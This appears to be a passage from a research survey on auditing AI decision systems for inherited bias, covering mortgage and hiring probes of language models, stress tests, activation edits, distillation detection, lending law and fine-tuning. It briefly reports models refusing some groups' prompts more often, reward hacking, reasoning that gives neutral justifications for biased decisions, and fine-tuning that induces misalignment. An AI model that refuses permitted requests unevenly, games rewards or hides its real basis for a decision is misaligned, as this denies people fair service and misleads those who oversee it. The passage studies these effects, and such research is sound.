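In medicine, random assignment is sometimes not an option. When doctors expect that an unconscious patient will not recover, they may withdraw life support, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes models meant to support such judgments. The usual corrections for missing outcomes are hard to justify here, because the doctors' forecasts determine which outcomes are observed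 and may depend on things they noticed at the bedside but did not record. The paper therefore uses ordinary tests where the outcome is certain and keeps the other cases in the evaluation by having experts estimate what would have happened. But if the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model that copied the doctors will appear to be right.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

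All these audits assume that the recorded outcome measures what matters. Suppose two groups commit offences equally often, but police arrest offenders in one group twice as often. A score that imitates police judgments might give the groups risks of 30% and 15%, and their later arrest rates would match. Distill-and-Compare would find no difference between the score and the outcomes. An outcome test that used arrests would be just as misleading, and releasing more defendants at random would only produce more arrest records with the same bias.

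Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes in the COMPAS data may reflect discrimination against Black people. COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier than those outcomes indicated, so if the outcomes overstate their risk, COMPAS is further from the truth than the audit suggests. An auditor could check for this with a small sample of true outcomes, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend to developers. An auditor could also use a second measure of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the care-management score with patients' chronic conditions.

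## Auditing without outcomes: probes, stress tests and records

Outcomes can be late, rare or missing. A borrower may take years to default on a mortgage, and a self-driving system may go months without a crash. Without outcomes, an auditor can still change an AI system's inputs and compare its answers, make its task harder until it fails, inspect its internal workings, or trace where its training labels came from.

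### Changing one attribute at a time

A paired probe is a correspondence experiment on an automated system, like Collier's test at St George's. An auditor can look for an inherited flaw by giving the same pairs to the existing procedure and the copy. A gap in both suggests that the copy inherited it, while a gap only in the copy suggests that training introduced it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues used paired probes to study how language models underwrite mortgages. They took 1,000 real American loan applications and made six versions of each, pairing each of three credit scores with an applicant described as Black and one described as white. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

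The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. Describing an applicant as Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The approval gap was 13.3 points among applicants with low credit scores. All eight models in the study recommended higher rates for Black applicants. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, answered only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants but nearly all of those about white applicants, so an auditor should count refusals as well as decisions.

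Real lenders' recent rates do not explain the models' gap. In a separate sample of approved loans, Bowen and colleagues found no racial gap in the lenders' rates after adjusting for credit risk. Black and white borrowers also fell behind on payments about equally often. The models may have learned the association from other text.

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap from 0.35 points to 0.14. Telling it to obey fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

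Newer experiments give mixed results. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its answers differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. If the name made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, so a split of 12 to 10 is no evidence of bias. The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, which excludes the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found when they signalled race through names.

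In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, with the same applicant finances but set in a mostly white area of the same city with a similar income level. Three of the four small open models they tested refused the original versions more often than the second versions. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York.

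The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

No instruction worked for all three. But the researchers did not use the prompt format from the models' instruction training, which may have weakened the effect. The applications also left out credit scores and stated the area's minority share as a number, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file.

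The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions about equally often but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it listed "other", a reason an applicant can do little about, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-area versions. Real lenders cite insufficient collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. Three of the models instead cited it more often for minority areas, although the loan was the same size relative to the property in both versions.

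### What a paired probe holds fixed

Like the correspondence experiment that missed the simulated favouritism towards certain degrees, a paired probe misses bias that works through correlated features. Suppose a model's score includes $\beta$ points for belonging to a group and $\gamma$ points for living in a certain district. If a share $p_1$ of the group and a share $p_0$ of everyone else live there, and nothing else differs, the average gap between them is

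$$\beta + \gamma\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

A probe that changes only group membership measures $\beta$. If the model does not use race but deducts 10 points from applicants in a district where 60% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants live, the probe finds no gap. The deduction still lowers the average score of Black applicants by 5 points more than that of white applicants.

The deduction might reflect a real difference in risk, or the model might have copied it from loan officers who avoided the district. An auditor could discover the deduction by changing the address, but would need outcomes or other evidence to decide whether it was justified.

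Even a probe of the right attribute can miss a bias that appears only in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models that were asked to screen job applicants and instructed not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. These gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gaps in the mortgage experiments ran in the opposite direction.

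Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added alumni network memberships from two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones to anonymous résumés, and the models still became biased. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines similar effects from other cultural clues in anonymised résumés.

### Making the task harder until the system fails

Paired probes use ordinary cases, but a safety margin matters only near failure. In a stress test, an auditor makes conditions steadily worse until the copy fails, then compares that point with the point where the incumbent fails.

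The expert driver in the braking example travels at 20 m/s, needs 35 metres to stop and starts reacting 40 metres from an obstacle. Suppose a copy drives the same car and starts from the same distance, but takes 0.7 seconds to react instead of 0.5. It needs 39 metres. Neither crashes in normal conditions, so an ordinary test gives both a perfect score. An auditor with a simulator could find how much worse conditions must become before each of them crashes:

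| What the auditor changes | Expert crashes beyond | Copy crashes beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay before braking | 0.25 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Overestimate of the distance | 5 metres | 1 metre |
| Loss of braking power | 17% | 4% |

The copy has only a fifth of the expert's margin for delay. The auditor should also combine faults, because each one uses up some of the same 5 metres. The expert can cope with either an extra delay of 0.15 seconds or a 10% loss of braking power, but would need almost 41 metres to cope with both.

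A similar test could work for a diagnostic model. The auditor could remove symptoms from a case description one at a time until the model misses the diagnosis, then give the same descriptions to clinicians.

In a long task, the auditor also has to decide which moments to test. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, developed a way to find the moments when a robot can least afford an error. They keep the imitating robot's policy fixed and train a second program, called an adversary, to make it fail by slightly changing its actions. In simplified form, the score for a situation $s$ is

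$$C(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} F(s, a+\delta) - F(s, a),$$

where $a$ is the expert's action, $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$, and $F$ is the estimated chance that the task fails. If the expert's action carries a 5% chance of failure and the worst small change raises this to 60%, the score is 0.55.

When a robot arm had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, the score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, before touching it. A small error at that point can prevent a stable grip, whereas the robot can usually correct an earlier one. Simpler measures, such as the distance to the hammer or the size of the movement, did not identify this moment. Ciftci and colleagues developed the score to improve training, but an auditor could use it to concentrate tests on the moments when errors matter most. The method needs many trial runs and an automatic way to check success.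 Unlike the proofs about aircraft networks, it can also miss failures, because the adversary may not find them all.

### Inspecting internal representations

Each layer of a neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can examine these for information that does not appear in the outputs.

Tripathy and Buckmann did this with the model that had treated Black and white names alike. For each pair of applications, they subtracted the activations for the white-named version from those for the Black-named version, then averaged the differences. Adding a large multiple of this average to the activations in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-named applicants into refusals. Shifting the activations for Black-named applicants in the opposite direction changed few decisions. Differences between names from the same racial group had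 much weaker effects, so the change seems to reflect race as well as the particular names.

This result is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because Tripathy and Buckmann had to add up to 40 times the average difference that the names produced to reverse nearly all the approvals. The experiment shows that the model contains information about race that could affect its decisions, but that information had no measurable effect in the ordinary test. The results also varied between models. The intervention worked best on Black-named applications in Qwen2.5-14B, and it did not reliably change decisions in Llama-3.1-8B.

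The choice of tool also affects what an auditor finds. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations down into separate, recognisable features, and found none related to race. An auditor who relied on sparse autoencoders alone might have concluded that the model held no information about race.

Karvonen and Marks connected internal representations to a bias that did affect decisions. Using a separate set of invented cases, they found a direction $u$ in the activations that distinguished Black from white applicants, and another for gender. They then replaced each activation $v$ with

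$$v + (b - v \cdot u)\,u,$$

where $v \cdot u$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black applicants average 1 on this measure and white applicants average 3, the edit gives every applicant a 2. It leaves the rest of the activation alone.

The edit reduced the hiring gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1, including when a college was the only clue to race. This suggests the models had been using those directions. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this and contained neutral justifications for biased decisions. But the researchers first discovered the bias with more realistic probes. Inspecting the models' internals then helped them explain and remove it. Companies behind closed models rarely give outsiders the access this requires.

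### Tracing where the labels came from

Records of a model's training can direct an auditor to flaws that would be hard to find by testing. Useful records would include:

- the officer, written rule or scorecard version behind each decision, and the policy in force at the time;
- any override, with the reason for it;
- whether each outcome label came from an observed outcome or a guess about a refused applicant;
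- the name and version of any teacher model, its relation to the student's starting weights, and the filters applied to its outputs.

If records show that one loan officer made a third of the refusals, an auditor could retrain the model without that officer's decisions and see which predictions change. The Earnest settlement requires the lender to keep similar records of its models and overrides. Records of the teacher model also matter, because reading the training data may not reveal traits passed on through subliminal learning.

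A developer may not disclose the teacher. Some companies' terms forbid training on their models' outputs, and according to Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, both Google and Anthropic reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026. Chen and Du designed a statistical test for it:

1. The auditor trains 50 "shadow" models on the suspected teacher's written reasoning, and another 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher.
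2. The auditor measures how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning on a set of questions.
3. For each question, the auditor calculates whether the suspect's result looks more like those of the distilled models or the independent ones, then adds up this evidence over all the questions.
4. The auditor compares the total with the independent models' totals.

If $k$ of $M$ independent models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

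$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}.$$

With 50 independent models, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

A single question separated the two kinds of model only weakly, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.67, but the test separated them perfectly over 500 questions. Adding up the questions helps because the average difference in the total grows in proportion to the number of questions, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If the questions were independent, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations on one question would become about 13 standard deviations over 500.

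The test identified every distilled suspect, with an estimated false-positive rate of about 2%. At those rates, if an auditor screened 1,000 models and 20 had learned from the teacher, the test would flag those 20 and about 20 that had not. More shadow models would allow a stricter threshold, but training them would take more compute.

The experiment was also small and favourable to the auditor. It used one main pair of models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Chen and Du assumed that the auditor had some of the questions used to train the suspect and could imitate the suspect's training procedure. The independent models learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning, so the results do not show whether the test can tell one teacher from another. When suspects learned from paraphrased reasoning, the test still detected them at a 5% threshold, but their scores were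 closer to those of the independent models.

### American lending law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of race or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more without adequate justification. A paired probe of race tests for disparate treatment, while the deduction for living in a certain district could be disparate impact.

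In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, with effect from 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the act does not authorise claims of disparate impact, which are based on a policy's effects. The bureau argued that the act's wording concerns discrimination, not effects, and that liability for effects could push lenders to consider race when designing policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many opponents cited the act's legislative history and said such liability was especially important for complex AI systems.

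Disparate treatment remains illegal, and some supporters of the change argued that this ban covers deliberately using a proxy for race. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change will probably matter most for credit cards, personal loans and some car and business loans, and does not affect state laws.

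The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, so the courts may reject the bureau's reading. On 29 October 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the groups representing them. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

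In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also issued revised joint guidance on managing models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that regulators will not criticise banks for failing to follow it.

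The model risk guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves banks to work out many of the risks themselves. The guidance would cover a conventional scorecard trained on old decisions but not a language model asked to make the same decisions.

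### Clinical tools and European law

A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits American hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care, whether the tools use AI or a simple formula. They had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search for such inputs would not have found the main problem with the care-management score, which left out race but used cost as its label. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool.

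The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must document the origin of the training data and examine it for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Lenders that use the systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

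Checking for bias requires a measure of fairness, and some measures treat past decisions as correct. Suppose loan officers approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Equalised odds, a common measure, requires a model to have the same error rates for both groups. If the labels are the officers' decisions, a model that copies them perfectly makes no errors for either group and passes, although it approves men 20 percentage points more often. Demographic parity, which compares approval rates, would reveal the gap.

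In 2021 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell called measures of the first kind "bias preserving". They argued that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, so organisations should not use such measures by default where past inequality has shaped the data. Demographic parity also has a drawback, because unequal approval rates do not prove bias.

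## What later fine-tuning repairs and what it leaves

A developer whose audit finds an inherited flaw could train a new model on better labels, but fine-tuning the existing one is usually cheaper. Fine-tuning can add information that the incumbent's records lacked, such as repayments, collisions or people's ratings of a model's answers. It removes an inherited habit only if the new training counters it strongly enough in the situations where it appears.

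### How far a reward can move a habit

Developers rarely let reward training change a model freely, because the model may lose useful skills or find a way to score well without doing the task. The standard constraint for language models, according to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), is a penalty for diverging from a reference model. This is normally the model as it was before reward training. Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the reference model's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the price of diverging. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

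$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero gives the answer:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose a driving model has copied people who roll through a certain kind of stop sign 90% of the time, and the reward for stopping is 1 point higher than for rolling through. The odds of rolling through start at 9 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies them by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, which leaves odds of about 1.22 to 1. The model still rolls through about 55% of the time.

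| Price of diverging ($\beta$) | Chance of rolling through after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% |

If the car always takes its most probable action, it still rolls through every such sign after the drop from 90% to 55%. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.46, it stops every time. A developer who tests only the car's choices could therefore see no improvement for a long time and then a complete one.

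If two actions earn the same reward, fine-tuning leaves their relative odds exactly as the model learned them from the existing procedure. For example, a reward that counts only collisions won't stop a driving model from rolling through stop signs at empty junctions. An action with zero probability also stays at zero, whatever reward it would have earned. A lender could train a model on its officers' decisions and then reward it with the profit on each loan. If the officers never lent to unemployed people and the model has learned this perfectly, it will never lend to them either, even when the loan would be profitable.

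The formula treats each situation separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training in one situation therefore changes behaviour in others, sometimes for the worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on behaviour that was appropriate in one context, then tested them in a context where it was not. In the tests on gender equality, the share of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. None of the training examples was objectionable, so a developer who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

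A strong penalty for changing the model limits the side effects of fine-tuning, but it also limits the repair. Shubham and colleagues fine-tuned small distilled models on pairs of better and worse answers, with penalties for changing the models' other predictions or their weights. Scores improved by 5 to 9% for ethics and 2 to 5% for truthfulness, while the models' ability to predict text worsened by at most 1.6%.

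### Adding a reward to imitation in driving

Cloned drivers are least reliable in situations that rarely appear in the recordings, and there a reward can take over. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Most of them worked at Waymo, a self-driving car company. Their policy learned from imitation and reward together, by maximising

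$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The imitation term covers only recorded situations. A car that has strayed into a situation no driver recorded therefore learns mainly from the reward.

The reward was zero unless the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and it became more negative from there. Lu and colleagues left the rest of good driving, such as making progress and braking smoothly, to imitation.

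The researchers tested the policy in simulation on ten-second scenes, which a separate model had ranked by how likely one of Waymo's own planners was to crash or nearly crash. In the hardest 1%, the policy trained with both imitation and a reward hit something or left the road over 38% less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. It also beat a policy trained on the reward alone, which tended to swerve and accelerate abruptly. When the researchers trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes, imitation alone did much worse than it had with more data, but the combined method still performed well.

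The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. More than half of the failures in the hardest scenes remained after fine-tuning. The reward also uses the same one-metre safety margin at every speed. One metre is a reasonable distance from a parked car at walking pace, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers it in a twentieth of a second. Any larger margin at speed still had to be learned by imitating the human drivers.

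Canevaro and colleagues tried a version of this method on the small network they had also trained by cloning alone. In traffic that reacted to the car, adding safety rewards raised the network's score from 32.4 to 78.1. It reached 86.5 with the team's own reward for staying close to the human driver's path. That reward added only 1.3 to 5.3 points when they used it to train networks adapted from three stronger planners, probably because those planners already had other protections against drifting off course.

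Much of this evidence concerns mistakes that imitation introduced, such as drifting out of a lane and failing to steer back. It shows less about faults in the human driving. A reward for closeness to the recorded path is highest when the car does exactly what the person did, so if the person followed other cars too closely, training would reinforce the habit. Lu and colleagues' reward could correct this habit only when the gap was less than a metre.

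### When the reward removes caution

People who demonstrate tasks for robots usually work slowly to avoid failed demonstrations, which waste time. In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) treat this slowness as a flaw to remove. They train a robot on demonstrations played back at a range of speeds, then fine-tune it with a reward of 1 for finishing the task, discounted so that finishing sooner is worth more. In simulated tasks, the robots became two to three times as fast and still succeeded over 99% of the time. After 16 minutes of practice, a real robot that moved objects from place to place did 1.8 times as much work in the same time.

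A discounted reward can favor a faster robot even if it fails more often. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, reduced by 1% for each step taken. Success is then worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.61 after 50. A robot that takes 50 steps and fails 30% of the time averages 0.42, more than one that takes 100 steps and never fails. Nam and colleagues' robots avoided this trade-off, perhaps because good technique allowed both speed and reliability in their tasks. But the researchers measured only success and time, so a robot that saved time by passing closer to fragile objects without touching them would have scored as purely better.

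The expert driver in the earlier braking example starts to react 40 metres from an obstacle, although 35 metres would be enough. Fine-tuning that rewards short journeys and penalises crashes favours a copy that waits until 35 metres. This copy would never crash in a simulator where the brakes always work and the sensors never lag, but on the road its first slow reaction would cause a crash. Developers can prevent this by simulating the rare faults that the margin protects against, but they first need to know what those faults are.

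Finding the limit also requires failures. In a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, a robot trained with Nam and colleagues' method failed about 16,000 times before it was twice as fast and succeeded 97% of the time. Developers can accept that many failures in a simulator but not with patients or on public roads.

Reward training can also spoil a sound policy by making it too cautious. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, studied how to decide which of 51 power generators to run over 72 hours. Systems that learned from rewards alone ran about twice as many generators as necessary, and their costs were 39 to 64% above the lowest possible.

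This happened because such systems discover better schedules by making random changes. A random change can switch off a generator that customers need, and the penalty for that is severe. If a schedule needs ten generators and each has a 2% chance of a random shutdown, at least one will be missing 18% of the time. Running spare generators is an inexpensive way to avoid the penalty, so the system learns to keep them, although nothing will switch generators off at random once training ends.

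Pramita and O'Sullivan then trained a system to imitate near-optimal schedules from conventional optimisation software. At first it ran few spare generators, but standard fine-tuning pushed it back towards running too many. More conservative fine-tuning avoided this and brought the system to within 2.6% of the lowest possible cost. They cite a common observation that fine-tuning can damage a good starting policy early on. Many methods train a second network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and its poor early estimates can steer the policy away from correct actions.

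Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed a robot model through 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on recorded actions. Its success on tasks like those in the training data rose almost throughout. On altered versions of the tasks, its success rose and then fell as the model lost a structure it had acquired in its earlier, broader training. A developer who tested only the familiar tasks would have kept training past the point where the model did best on the altered ones. The evidence comes from six checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

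### Recalibrating clinical models

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can recalibrate it by adjusting its probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs locally. Suppose 10% of patients had a disease where developers trained the model, but only 5% have it at the new hospital. If the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, the hospital should multiply the odds in each prediction by 0.47. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes 11%.

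Recalibration needs few local records, but it keeps every patient in the same order, so the AUC does not change. It also only makes the predictions fit the label better. The care-management score already matched costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so recalibrating it on local costs would not have helped the sicker Black patients it ranked too low, and correcting their ranking required a different label.

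Recalibration is more promising when a model ranks patients well within each group but applies a poor cut-off. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 117 models that read chest X-rays at two hospitals. The AUC did not differ significantly by race in any of them. But at one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false-positive rates by race, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays of people without the condition. At the other, 54 did, with a median gap of 6.

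A model can rank the patients within each group correctly and still flag more healthy people from one group than the other. This happens when healthy people in one group tend to get higher scores and a single cut-off applies to both groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 more models. Some of these were trained on racially balanced sets of images, so balancing the training data did not reliably prevent it.

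A hospital could close the gap without retraining the model by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But it would have to record patients' race and use it in decisions, a practice many doctors now oppose in other formulas. The correction also might not work at another hospital, so each would need to measure its own gap. If the median gap is 12 points at one hospital and 6 at another, an adjustment that closes the first gap could overshoot by about 6 points at the second hospital, even if the same group is affected at both.

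The measurement also depends on the recorded findings. If radiologists tend to miss a disease in one group, some of the warnings counted as false alarms in that group are correct, and training a model to avoid them would restore the radiologists' error.

### Reweighting loan records

Credit researchers often try to reduce a model's unequal treatment of groups by changing how it learns from the same records. In reweighting for fairness, a lender weights the records so that group membership and default are unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose it has 800 loans to group A, of which 80 defaulted, and 200 loans to group B, of which 60 defaulted. The overall default rate is 14%. If group B had defaulted at that rate, it would have 172 good loans and 28 bad ones instead of 140 and 60. The lender therefore counts each good loan in group B as 1.23 loans and each bad one as 0.47, and calculates group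 A's weights by the same method.

Adversarial debiasing trains one network to predict whether applicants will default and a second to predict each applicant's group from the first network's output. The first network is also trained to make the second's predictions fail.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared these methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A common measure is the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by everyone else's. A simple model that used no sensitive attributes had a ratio of 0.67, the same as if a lender approved 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of everyone else. Among applicants who would repay, the model's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

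| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (logistic regression) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than the simple model but treated the groups less equally. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84 but removed nearly half of the network's advantage in accuracy. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume.

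The lender needs evidence beyond the ratio to tell whether the original gap was an error. If group B in the example would default three times as often as group A on new loans, a model trained on the reweighted records would underestimate group B's risk, and some of the extra borrowers would have debts they could not repay. If the old records exaggerated group B's risk, the same weights would make the model more accurate.

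Neither reweighting nor adversarial training adds outcomes for refused applicants. Reweighting only changes how much existing records count, and the adversary only tests whether predictions reveal an applicant's group. Like reject inference, both methods rearrange information the lender already has.

### Where language models get their biases

During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses to instructions, which is called instruction tuning, and often on people's preferences between responses. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showed that a program could pick up human-like biases from ordinary writing. Later studies followed gender bias through the pretraining of particular models. But in 2024, Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that models showed stronger cognitive biases after instruction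 tuning than before, which suggested that fine-tuning was the cause.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times each. They measured 32 biases with pairs of questions. In a test for anchoring, for example, both questions are about what share of a budget to allocate, but one first mentions a figure of 74%. An unbiased model would give the same answer to both.

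Models had more similar biases when they started from the same pretrained model than when they were fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models fall into groups, grouping them by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

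A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Fine-tuning also mattered. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most of the models with swapped fine-tuning data kept the sign of the model they started from. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of a bias that became visible only with fine-tuning. The two models also have different designs, so the main experiment cannot separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the design.

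*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed social stereotypes through more than 780 checkpoints. It compared the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In one OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. The preference was strongest where the stereotyped words often occurred together in the training text.

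Fine-tuning changed these preferences only modestly. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2. Racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three. These tests may understate the effect of fine-tuning, because they measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence, while fine-tuning mainly shapes how it responds to users. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

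### Open and hidden prejudice

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what models associate with African Americans when a question mentions race and when only dialect suggests it. Without mentioning race, the researchers gave models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard English, and asked what the writer was like. In a hypothetical trial where the tweet was the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

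To see what feedback training changes, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which developers had trained on people's ratings. They took the adjectives each model most strongly associated with African Americans and scored them from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the question named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect differed | −1.15 | −1.03 |

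Open stereotypes became much more favourable, but the change in hidden ones was small and could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The formula for reward training implies the same result, because a reward that does not depend on dialect leaves the old associations in place. But the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

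Some rewards may strengthen the prejudice. Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then use it to score a language model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that such reward models often score text in standard English higher than text in African American dialect.

The problem persists in newer models, and even the progress on open prejudice looks fragile. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured standard English, and the gaps grew when the models rated both tweets together, as a system that ranks job applicants might. When the researchers also named the dialects in these comparisons, the gaps grew further in two of the models.

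They then trained Llama-3.1-8B directly against the bias, to give each dialect tweet the rating it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for half of the traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but widened it for others, including intelligence. In side-by-side comparisons, which the training had not covered, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

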